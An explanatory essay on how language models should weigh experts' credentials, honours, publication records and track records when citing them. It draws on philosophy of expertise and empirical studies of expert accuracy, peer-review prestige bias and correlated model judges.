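# How language models should weigh credentials against track records when citing experts

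## What it means for a language model to cite an expert

People often ask language models like ChatGPT and Claude technical questions, such as whether a drug is safe in pregnancy or what a new kind of battery will cost. Informed people disagree on some of these questions, and the person asking cannot settle the matter alone. The model's answer then usually relies on someone's authority. It names a specialist, mentions what "experts say", or states one side's view as fact. Goldman (2001) traces the human version of this problem to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Most later work in philosophy starts from Goldman's article, *Experts*.

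Suppose a user asks whether sodium-ion batteries will be cheaper than lithium-ion batteries by 2030. A professor of electrochemistry, who holds a chair at a well-known university and has won a major prize, thinks not. A forecaster with no title and no degree in the field puts the chance at 70 per cent. Over six years this forecaster has published probabilities on some 200 questions about battery prices and production, and has done well on them. (Both people are imaginary.)

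The model makes three separate choices. First, it can name the professor, the forecaster, both or neither. Second, it chooses how to describe them. Calling them "a leading electrochemist" and "a blogger" favors the professor before the reader sees either view, while "a chemist who does not study prices" and "a forecaster with 200 scored predictions" favors the forecaster, and all four descriptions could be true. Third, it chooses whose view to state as the answer. A reply that opens with "Probably not" and mentions the forecaster in its final line presents the professor's view as the answer, even if it names both.

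A model can get an expert's name from its training or from documents that a search retrieves or the user supplies. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) uses this division to sort 134 papers on the subject. A model can also combine the two by recalling an answer from training and then attaching a page that happens to agree with it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) calls such a citation correct but unfaithful. An expert's name under an answer therefore doesn't prove that the expert's work produced it. Van Dort and Heuss traced the inner workings of a small open model and found that its decision to add a citation depended heavily on a shallow cue, whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document.

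### Four signals

A **credential** is a degree, licence, post or institutional affiliation that certifies training or standing. It directly records the judgment of other specialists at the time they gave it. On Goldman's account, they certify a trainee once they are satisfied that the trainee has mastered what they consider the field's fundamental methods and basic facts. A doctorate in electrochemistry therefore shows that its holder once agreed with the examiners about electrochemistry, but it contains no information about battery prices in 2030.

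An **honorary title** is a prize, fellowship, honorary degree or form of address that a body gives in recognition of something a person did, often long before, without testing the person's competence. In the handbook chapter *Experts*, Grundmann observes that certificates and awards mostly reflect past expertise, and gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS.

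A **publication record** is what a person has published, where it appeared, and how often it has been cited. The usual summary is the h-index, the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each. These figures measure output and attention. Grundmann notes that controversial papers and survey articles attract a lot of citations. Peer reviewers accept papers that they find important and well argued, but they may not believe the conclusions.

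A **track record**, in Goldman's sense, is a person's past checkable claims, especially predictions, compared with what happened. (Academics often use the phrase more broadly, for publications, grants and prizes.) None of the other three signals makes this comparison. Its weakness is limited coverage. Grundmann thinks it suits astrophysics or chemistry but not history, mathematics or philosophy, which yield few predictions of the right kind, and that laypeople often cannot understand the laboratory results that confirm a prediction.

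In the battery case, the professor has the first three signals and the forecaster has the fourth. Weighing them against each other is difficult mostly because the professor's signals are several judgments by colleagues, nearly all about chemistry, while the forecaster's is a list of results about prices, and the two have no common unit.

### The novice and the two experts

Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. A novice either has no opinions in the field or has too little confidence in them to use them as a test. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with their own, but a novice cannot. Goldman calls the experts *putative*, meaning that others present them as experts, because the novice does not yet know whether either of them knows more than anyone else. The task does not seem hopeless, since a juror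 who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

Being an expert is different from being reputed to be one. For Goldman, an expert has a substantial body of true beliefs about the field, more than the vast majority of people have, and the skill to apply them to new questions. Having more true beliefs than a badly misinformed public is not enough. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not the belief is right. Philosophers still disagree about how to define expertise. Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* ties it to the capacity to advance a field, while other accounts tie it to the help an expert can give laypeople. Expertise and reputation remain distinct on either view, and three of the four signals bear on reputation first.

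Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use.

The novice can first consider the experts' own arguments. The novice cannot check much of what an expert says, and so can seldom reason from the premises to the conclusion, but can still watch how the experts answer each other. If the professor answers every objection and the forecaster answers none, that is some sign that the professor knows the subject better, though an unreliable one, since a well-coached debater can give the same impression.

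Then there is agreement from other experts, where Goldman supplies some probability theory. Let H be the disputed claim. When an expert X believes H, the weight of that evidence depends on how likely X's belief would be if H were true, compared with how likely it would be if H were false:

$$\frac{P(X \text{ believes } H \mid H)}{P(X \text{ believes } H \mid \text{not } H)}$$

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice multiplies this by a further ratio:

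$$\frac{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H)}{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ \text{not } H)}$$

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence, as with a guru's followers. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Counting the people who agree helps only to the extent that their judgements are partly independent.

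The third kind of evidence is appraisal by people who know the field, which for Goldman includes credentials. The fourth is evidence of the expert's interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which Friedberg and colleagues found that 38 per cent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole discipline is harder for a novice to detect, because the other experts the novice would consult have it too.

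The last kind of evidence Goldman considers is track records, which he thinks may be the novice's best. He argues that someone who knows nothing of a field may be able to check a claim later that they couldn't judge when the expert made it. For example, anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happens or whether an air conditioner runs again after a repair. Goldman adds that if a few people have shown by results that they know their field, it is reasonable to expect something similar of the people they train and vouch for. On this view, credentials get part of their worth from the track records of earlier experts. Goldman admits that novices often can't check track records in practice, such as when a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up an expert witness's past.

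### The objection that judging experts takes expertise

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are sensible things to look at, but argues that using them well takes the expertise that the novice lacks.

Only an insider can tell whether an expert's view is independent enough, because scientists rely on one another constantly and how much reliance is too much varies from field to field. Some papers have hundreds of authors, and a biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust. Credentials don't settle long-running disputes either, because both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. A track record may not cover the judgment in question. Brake pads that work well show that a mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones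 needed replacing. Track records are also hard to assess because experts sometimes disagree about what happened. One estimate links the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, while other research finds that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession.

Levy concludes that people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have. A reader who trusts universities extends that trust to the professor, while a reader who trusts other institutions applies the same criteria just as carefully and chooses a different expert. Levy compares a novice who judges between experts to an expert who judges questions in another field, a practice philosophers call epistemic trespassing and regard as unreliable.

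Grundmann is also sceptical of most of the criteria, but suggests that laypeople treat membership of the scientific community as the mark of minimal expertise and then follow any large consensus within it. That is sound advice about whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. It helps little with the batteries, because there may be no consensus and the rule would exclude the forecaster from the start, regardless of their track record.

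Levy's argument is strongest for the disputes Levy mostly discusses, climate change and Covid policy, where the relevant outcomes are hard to measure or organised parties work to obscure the record. It is weaker elsewhere. Levy holds that where a record is plain enough for novices to read, they have usually read it already and the dispute is over. This seems hasty, because checking even a plain record can take a lot of work. Hardly anyone who wonders about battery prices will read 200 old forecasts and look up how each one turned out, so the record can go unused for years.

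### Whether a language model is a novice

A language model with a search tool can do that reading in minutes. It can also follow many technical arguments, so in much of science it isn't a novice by Goldman's definition. It can check whether a second research group ran its own experiment or only cited the first group's, and the second ratio above depends on facts like that. Goldman also allows a weak sense of "expert" for someone who knows the state of the evidence and who holds which view, but who may be wrong on the main question, and current models fit that description fairly well.

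Whether language models are experts in a stronger sense depends on the task. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but passes on answers from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max is nearly always right but is not a mathematician, because he cannot reason from the evidence. A model that only relays what specialists have written is in the same position, except on derivations it can rework itself.

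Part of a scientist's skill is knowing what *not* to read. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) argues that scientists learn this through long face-to-face contact in expert groups, which models have never had. On this view, models mostly echo mainstream science because it dominates technical writing on the internet. The same researchers asked several models to write up an invented finding by LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy system. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.1, which the paper used for its main demonstration, so those particular mistakes may well be gone. The argument about knowing what not to read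 looks more durable, since much of what specialists tell one another about whose work to ignore is never written down.

Levy's objection also applies to models. A model's starting trust comes from its training text, much as a person's comes from upbringing and newspapers, and a model can extend that trust without examining it. In the tests in *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), the higher the endorser's stated rank, the further models shifted toward the endorsed answer, even when it was wrong. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists. The models did worse where the economists disagreed, which is where someone has to choose between experts.

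The size of the audience matters too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models had more than one billion active users, CTV News reported. A person who trusts the wrong expert misleads a few friends at most, whereas a model repeats the mistake with everyone who asks. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how its model Claude should behave, treats Claude's decisions about how to respond as more like policies than individual choices, and warns that nudging people toward Claude's views could have "an outsized effect on society". Anthropic still wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even where official scientific bodies take another position, and wants Claude to disagree with experts when there is good reason.

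Goldman's second ratio is one way to see the risk. If a million people take the professor's view of batteries from the same model, their agreement carries no more weight than the model's single judgment, even though a count would show a million people who hold that view.

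## Deciding whether an answer needs an expert at all

Before a model compares the professor with the forecaster, it should check whether the question needs either of them, since many technical questions don't. It can sort questions by going down this table and stopping at the first row that fits.

| Kind of question | How to recognise it | What to cite |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | A proof, calculation, program or dataset answers it | The proof, code or data, naming its author only for credit |
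| Forecast | The answer depends on something that hasn't happened yet | Past rates and trends, then probabilities from people with scored forecasts |
| Settled | Nearly all informed people agree, and enough of them checked for themselves | A review of the whole field's evidence, in preference to one eminent person |
| Disputed | Informed people disagree after seeing the same evidence | The best case for each side, and the point on which they differ |

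A model should first ask whether it can check the answer, because if it can, the other questions are unnecessary. An eclipse in 2130 is in the future, but anyone with the orbital data can calculate it, so nobody needs an astronomer's opinion. The model should ask whether a question is a forecast before asking whether it is settled, because people can agree about the future even when none of them can know it.

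Most real questions combine several kinds of claims, and it helps to separate them. In the battery case, last year's prices are data, and it is settled that sodium is far more abundant than lithium. Chemists may dispute how cheap the carbon in a sodium-ion battery can get, and the price in 2030 is a forecast. The professor may be the right source on the carbon and the forecaster on the price, in which case the answer can cite both without ranking them.

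### A proof against an expectation

A recent result in mathematics shows how little an expert's standing matters once someone can check the claim. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations. The matrix multiplication exponent is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be less than 2, because any method must produce all n² entries of the product.

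By 2024 the best matrix multiplication methods had reached an exponent of about 2.371. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that many researchers expected the true value to be 2. They had no proof. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions on the matter to "a sense of how the world should be".

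In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The first half is a method that reaches 9/4, which OpenAI had published in October. Rafael Pass soon proved it independently, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it for other specialists. The second half proves that no method can do better. If one could, a certain kind of network could be compressed repeatedly until it fell below a minimum that a separate argument establishes. OpenAI formalised the result in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof.

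A user who asks for the exponent should therefore get 9/4, with the proof and its formal version as the sources. The answer can mention, as history, that many researchers expected 2. It shouldn't say that experts disagree, or balance the proof against a famous professor's doubts, unless the professor has found an error in it. A computer program with no credentials wrote the proof, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is right.

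The model still has to look at what the formal check covers. According to Maier, the Lean proof shows the value of the exponent for programs that add, subtract and multiply. The manuscript also allows division, and gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for every size of matrix. A model should cite the manuscript for that minimum and say that the Lean proof doesn't include it. The difference matters because in October OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts, none of them formalised, after a sign error was found.

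This example also shows that a question can move from one row to another. A model trained before October 2026 would have learned that the exponent was an open problem with a best known value of 2.371. A model needs to search before deciding which row a question belongs in, especially in a fast-moving field.

### Which experts have had a chance to learn

Forecasts and disputes do call for judgment, and some experts' judgment is much better than others'. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and admired their skill. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer cues that predict outcomes, and the expert must have had a chance to learn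 those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he gave them the disease and his track record would have looked excellent.

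The psychologist James Shanteau noticed in *Competence in experts* (1992) that researchers' opinion of experts depended on which experts they studied. Those who found experts flawed had mostly looked at fields that deal with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who found them impressive had looked at static fields such as physics. He lists astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts among the professions with real expertise, and stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts among the poor performers.

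Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both lists. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule. A model should therefore check whether the person has learned to do this particular task, which a job title seldom shows. The expert's confidence is no help either, since people can't reliably tell their skilled intuitions from their unskilled ones.

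The two conditions apply to intuition, and an expert who works from data may do well without them. Where cues are weak, a simple statistical rule often beats the expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared such rules with human judgment. The rule did better in 63 studies, the human did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. When a question is a forecast, a language model should look for a past rate or a statistical model before it looks for an expert.

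Weather forecasting meets both conditions. A forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, and does this thousands of times. A model can cite tomorrow's forecast with few caveats, though Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters do worse with hail than with temperature and rain.

Obstetricians soon learn which drugs make pregnant patients feel sick, but they have almost no chance to learn from their own patients which ones cause rare birth defects. If a drug raises the rate of a defect from 1 in 1,000 births to 2 in 1,000, a doctor who has followed 100 women on the drug will probably have seen no cases, just as if the drug were harmless. On this question, the model should cite a large study or a birth registry rather than an obstetrician, however eminent.

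In AI forecasting, whether an answer needs an expert depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Someone who predicts the next models' test scores learns within months whether they were right, and can make many such predictions. Someone who predicts when AI will do most human work has had no outcome to learn from. AI researchers get daily feedback on whether a change to a system improved it, which is good training for building AI but teaches them little about when AI will reach that point.

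The nearest well-studied case to long-range AI forecasting is long-range political forecasting, where Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, had earlier argued more broadly that expertise beyond a minimal level is of little value in forecasting change of any kind. AI may be more predictable than politics if performance keeps rising steadily with computing power, but over decades it also depends on laws, investment and future discoveries. For a long-range question about AI, a model does best to cite several forecasts with their dates and reasons, and to present none of them as *the* expert view.

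### When agreement counts as evidence

A question belongs in the "settled" row only if the people who agree are more independent than the followers of Goldman's guru. A second expert can add evidence by reaching the view through a separate route, such as a new experiment, or by examining a colleague's reasons, thinking of objections the colleague missed, and finding that those objections fail. Either way, the second expert might have caught an error if there had been one. A small group that has done this can outweigh a larger one that hasn't. In Goldman's example, creationists would not deserve more trust than evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

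The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how the experts influenced one another may assume they didn't. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field very often take ideas from the same third person. Goldman seems right, and a model that can look up who ran which experiment rarely needs the assumption anyway.

For numerical estimates, such as a battery price, there is a simple way to measure the loss. Suppose n experts each give an estimate, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of their average is

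$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of m fully independent experts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Twenty experts whose errors have a correlation r of 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent experts. Two hundred of them still count as less than 2, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reaches the same limit for experts who give probabilities. Agreement alone doesn't show that r is high, since good thermometers also agree with one another because they are all right.

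The formula assumes, as *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) sets out, that the experts' errors average zero and have equal variances, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation. The paper also assumes normally distributed errors, though the calculation above doesn't need this. If a whole field is too optimistic, the errors don't average zero, and adding more experts from that field won't remove the bias.

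Experts' opinions are seldom all equally correlated in practice, and this affects how much weight a model should give each one. Suppose ten of the twenty experts belong to one school of thought, with a correlation of 0.9 among themselves, and the other ten are independent of everybody. A plain average of all twenty is worth about 4 independent opinions. If the model instead counts the school as roughly one opinion and each of the other experts as one, the twenty are worth about 11. The model usually can't measure r for human experts, since few of them have answered enough of the same questions, but it can often tell who belongs to the same school.

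Researchers *can* measure r for language models, and it is high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers label the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. So when a model asks other models to confirm its answer, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

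A more independent panel isn't always more accurate, though. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. Three strong models from different companies made such similar errors that they counted as only 1.4 independent judges, while a mixed panel of eleven, including weaker models, counted as 3.8. Yet on one of the two test sets, the strong models' majority vote was right 93 per cent of the time, against 92 for the mixed panel. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of independent judges doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

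### Whether to defer to a consensus

The case for deferring to experts is that people who work on a question are usually better informed about it than the model. If several groups have separately tested and confirmed a claim that the model doubts, it is more likely that the model has missed something than that every group was wrong.

A consensus depends on whom the model counts. Most philosophers are atheists, for instance, while most philosophers of religion are theists, so anyone who picks the group after seeing the opinions can get either answer. This is mostly a reason to choose the group before looking at its members' opinions, based on what they have done to test the claim.

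The case against deferring to experts is that they copy one another, so a whole field can be wrong for decades. The expected exponent of 2 looks like an example, but the researchers who expected it also said that the problem was open. A model that had deferred to them in 2025 would have answered, correctly, that nobody knew the exponent, that it was at most about 2.371, and that many people expected 2. The mistake would have been to report a shared hunch as a settled result. Copying among experts also isn't evidence for a dissenter's view, since the dissenter may have copied someone too.

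Specialists now consult language models too. If models repeat the consensus and specialists then repeat the models' answers, agreement grows without anyone checking the claim. A model can avoid adding to this by giving the consensus as its answer and separately reporting any calculation or test it ran, even if the result contradicts the consensus.

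## What credentials, honours and publications say about accuracy

The easiest things for a model to find out about an expert are their degrees, posts, prizes and papers. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson suggests that laypeople use these to rank experts. As Levy describes her scheme, a doctorate ranks above a master's, which ranks above a bachelor's. Active researchers rank above people who only have a doctorate, and winners of major grants and awards rank highest. This ranking is useful only if higher-ranked people are right more often. On current evidence, moving up the lower levels makes some difference to accuracy, but moving up the higher ones makes hardly any.

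### Degrees and licences

A university grants a degree after examinations and, for a doctorate, a thesis that a few specialists have read and approved. A licensing body allows someone to practise a profession such as medicine after a test of competence. A doctor who qualified in 1985 was tested on the medicine of that time. But a licence can be withdrawn later, while a degree lasts for life, so a current licence is slightly more recent evidence than a degree.

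A degree can also mislead because its subject is much broader than any one question. A doctorate in chemistry may rest on four years' work on a single family of compounds, and the certificate doesn't show which.

Even so, training does help. In a review of earlier research in *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) report that experts generally estimate facts in their own area better than laypeople do, and that the advantage is largest on problems of middling difficulty. Presumably novices can also get the easy problems right, and nearly everybody gets the hardest ones wrong.

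### Posts and institutions

Universities choose professors mostly by their publications, grants and letters from others in the field, so much of the information in the title of professor is already in the publication record. Other employers can use whatever titles they like, and a private institute can make anyone a senior fellow. Levy notes that the groups that set out to cast doubt on climate science created their own institutions and prizes. A model that reads "senior fellow" should look up the institute before it repeats the title.

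An expert's role shows who pays them and what they see at work, which a degree can't. If the professor of electrochemistry also advises a company that makes lithium-ion batteries, they may know real production costs, and they also have a reason to doubt the cheaper rival. Both facts are more useful to the reader than the name of the university.

### Whether highly regarded experts are more accurate

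Burgman and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010, with 123 people who worked in medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science, ecology and conservation. They ranged from relative novices to people with 50 years' experience or more than 200 publications. The participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute each. Each person then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and the others would do on a test.

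The test had between five and ten factual questions, and the organisers had the answers from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases. For each question, participants gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. They then saw one another's answers, in most cases discussed them, and answered again. Burgman and colleagues scored each person by how far their best guesses were from the truth.

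The participants largely agreed about who would do well. In every workshop, people's ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94. The ratings also correlated with years of experience, at between 0.49 and 0.84, and less consistently with publications and qualifications.

The ratings were much less closely related to accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, where a positive number means that better-regarded people did better. None was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that qualifications, publications and experience are often poor guides to performance, and that the only way to find accurate experts is to test them.

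These tests could easily have missed a modest link between reputation and accuracy. Each workshop had at most 25 people, and in a group of 20 a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. Most of the correlations were in the expected direction, four out of six before the discussion and five out of six after it. Their average, weighted by workshop size, was about 0.18 in both rounds, which is still not clearly different from zero. If that correlation is real, reputation accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy, far less than the participants expected.

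The results are also more relevant to reputation than to degrees. The correlations Burgman and colleagues report are between accuracy and peer ratings, which were only weakly related to qualifications in four of the six workshops.

The average of a group's answers after discussion was usually about as good as, or better than, the answers its best-regarded member gave before the discussion. This comparison somewhat favours the group, because discussion improved accuracy in every workshop.

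A larger study found even less sign that standing helps. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked academics to predict how hard nearly 10,000 online workers would try at a dull task, which was to press two keys in turn for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The task had 18 versions, which differed mainly in a paragraph about the reward. Some workers earned a few cents per hundred points, some earned money for charity, and some heard how well others had done. DellaVigna and Pope showed the academics the average scores for three versions and asked them to predict the other 15. They received complete answers from 208 people, mostly behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists.

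None of the usual marks of a leading academic was associated with better predictions. Assistant professors were, if anything, more accurate than full professors, and doctoral students did at least as well as the academics. The least-cited third of the academics had the smallest errors. People who had published on the subject of a treatment, such as charitable giving, were no better at predicting that treatment's effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than 8 points, compared with a typical error of 169 points.

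This is no reason to prefer obscure experts. When DellaVigna and Pope considered rank, citations and field together, none had a significant effect in either direction. They also wondered whether famous academics had rushed the survey, but those academics spent no less time on it than the others. The academics had expected the 15 most-cited among them to do better than the rest.

DellaVigna and Pope gave the same survey to people without the academics' training. Undergraduates were somewhat less accurate than the academics, MBA students were clearly less accurate, and online workers did much worse, missing by nearly 100 points more on average. But all the groups were about equally good at ranking the treatments from least to most effective. The non-experts' mistake was to guess too low a score overall, which made most of their predictions wrong by a similar amount.

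The value of an expert depended on the question. Academics were better at predicting *how much* a reward would raise effort, but almost anyone could predict about as well which reward would work best. For both questions, asking several people helped, and it reduced error much more than seeking out the most eminent academic would have. Averaging the predictions of just five academics cut the typical error from 169 points to 114, and the average of all 208 missed by 93.

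### How a credential can be useful and still not rank experts

Training improves accuracy, but additional credentials, honours and publications do not. Much of the explanation is range restriction, a statistical effect in which a correlation that is strong across a whole population shrinks when everyone in the sample comes from a narrow part of it.

Suppose ten people estimate the price of a battery. Five of them have no training, and their estimates miss by 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34 dollars. The other five are specialists:

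| Specialist | Years of training | Error in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 11 |
| B | 9 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 12 |
| D | 11 | 9 |
| E | 12 | 10 |

Across all ten people, the correlation between training and accuracy is 0.96, and every specialist is more accurate than every layperson. Among the five specialists alone, the correlation is only 0.1. The specialist with the most training ranks third in accuracy, and the most accurate has less training than three of the others. A model that used training to exclude the laypeople would do very well, but picking the specialist with the most training would then be no better than picking one at random.

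There is a standard formula for the size of the effect. Let r be the correlation between training and accuracy among everybody, and let u be the spread of training among the experts divided by its spread among everybody, with both spreads measured as standard deviations. The correlation among the experts is then

$$r_{\text{experts}}=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

If r is 0.6 and experts' training varies a quarter as much as the general population's, the correlation among experts is 0.15/0.81, or about 0.18. This equals the workshop average, but the inputs are invented, so the match isn't evidence for the explanation. The example only shows that the link can be weak among experts even when it is strong in the population. The formula assumes that accuracy rises with training in a straight line, and that accuracy varies equally among people with the same training at every level of training.

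In two workshops, Burgman and colleagues found that peers' ratings of participants were almost unrelated to qualifications. They explain this by noting that everyone there had a relevant postgraduate qualification, so qualifications couldn't distinguish one participant from another.

The study of academics needs a different version of the explanation, because its participants varied a great deal in citations and rank but little in their skill at this task. DellaVigna and Pope checked whether people who predicted one treatment well also predicted the others well. The correlation between a person's errors on different treatments was 0.29 among non-experts but only 0.09 among the academics. A simple model they fitted to the data implied that the academics were more accurate on average than the non-experts and also more alike in skill. If everyone in a group has nearly the same skill, neither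 citations nor anything else can do much to identify the better forecasters.

Range restriction may be only part of the explanation. Citations might reflect something other than accuracy, such as originality, in which case they wouldn't predict accuracy in a broader sample either. The tests were also so short, at five or fifteen questions, that luck could put a good expert below a mediocre one, which weakens any correlation. These explanations are hard to separate with either study's data. All of them are reasons for a model to treat a credential as an entry requirement, and to stop comparing credentials once the candidates have met it.

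How useful a credential is to a model depends on who else the model could cite. A search for battery prices may bring up salespeople, hobbyists and chemists, and a relevant degree separates these people quite well. If the search brings up two electrochemists who disagree, knowing that one is a full professor and the other an assistant professor doesn't help the model choose between them.

### Honours and famous names

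Committees award honours, usually choosing among nominated candidates. A major prize committee may examine the winner's past work carefully, but it can't examine what the winner will say ten years later. Neither of the two studies of accuracy compared prize-winners with other experts, so there is little direct evidence that an honour predicts accuracy once the holder's training is known.

The evidence is better on how an honour changes other experts' opinions. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper by two members of their own team. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was early in his career and had 42. They worked at the same institute, so reviewers could not be reacting to a difference in affiliation.

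A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison the invitation named no author, and reviewers who accepted then received a manuscript with Smith's name on it, Inoua's name, or no name. The text was otherwise identical. These reviewers sent in 313 reports:

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or only minor revision |
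|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Some of the gap could be reasonable. If Smith's earlier papers were better than average, a reviewer who can't check every step has some reason to expect that this one is sound too. But the reviewers could read the whole paper, and those who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks to details they could judge for themselves, such as whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Smith's Nobel prize seems to give little reason to rate those more highly. Huber and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing makes people rate related things more highly.

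Their experiment can't show which reviewers were right, since nobody has an independent measure of the paper's quality. It also covers only one paper, one laureate and one journal. In a further test, where the invitation named the author, the reviewers who agreed to read a paper by Inoua were milder. The penalty for his name was no longer significant, but the advantage of Smith's name remained. Other evidence on prestige bias is mixed. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that there are few controlled experiments and that they can reach incompatible conclusions. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found little sign that reviewers of abstracts favour authors from prestigious countries or institutions.

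If the halo effect is as large as it looks, honours and publications are partly the same signal. A prize makes it easier to publish, publication brings citations, and citations help to win the next prize. A model that counts prizes, publications and citations as independent evidence of an expert's accuracy makes the same mistake as one that counts twenty economists from one school of thought as twenty independent opinions.

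### Claims outside the expert's field

An honour misleads most when its holder speaks outside the field it recognises. Linus Pauling won the Nobel prizes in chemistry and peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the claim and found that the doses did neither. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses the case to introduce the problem of experts who judge questions in fields where they lack the evidence, or the skills to interpret it.

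Trespassing is often less obvious than this, because many questions belong to several fields at once. Ballantyne calls these questions *hybridized*. The price of sodium-ion batteries in 2030 is an example, since it depends on manufacturing, the lithium market and perhaps tariffs, as well as on the professor's chemistry.

Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. This is fair to say about astrology, but people easily dismiss fields they have never studied. Another is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter, but then it is puzzling that informed people are still arguing.

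Ballantyne expects trespassers to defend themselves most often by arguing that their skills carry over. In more than a century of research, psychologists have found that skills carry over best between similar situations. In one experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. But in Brazil, children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. An astrophysicist who turns to philosophy, or a chemist who turns to medicine, is making a bigger jump than those children did.

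On this argument, an outsider needs a track record in the new field, because success in the old one doesn't show that the skills carried over. Ballantyne compares the trespasser to a classical pianist who claims to be able to play bebop without having studied it, and who ought to show it by playing some. In the battery case this test favours the forecaster, who has no degree in the field but has made 200 predictions in it, over the professor, who may have made none about prices.

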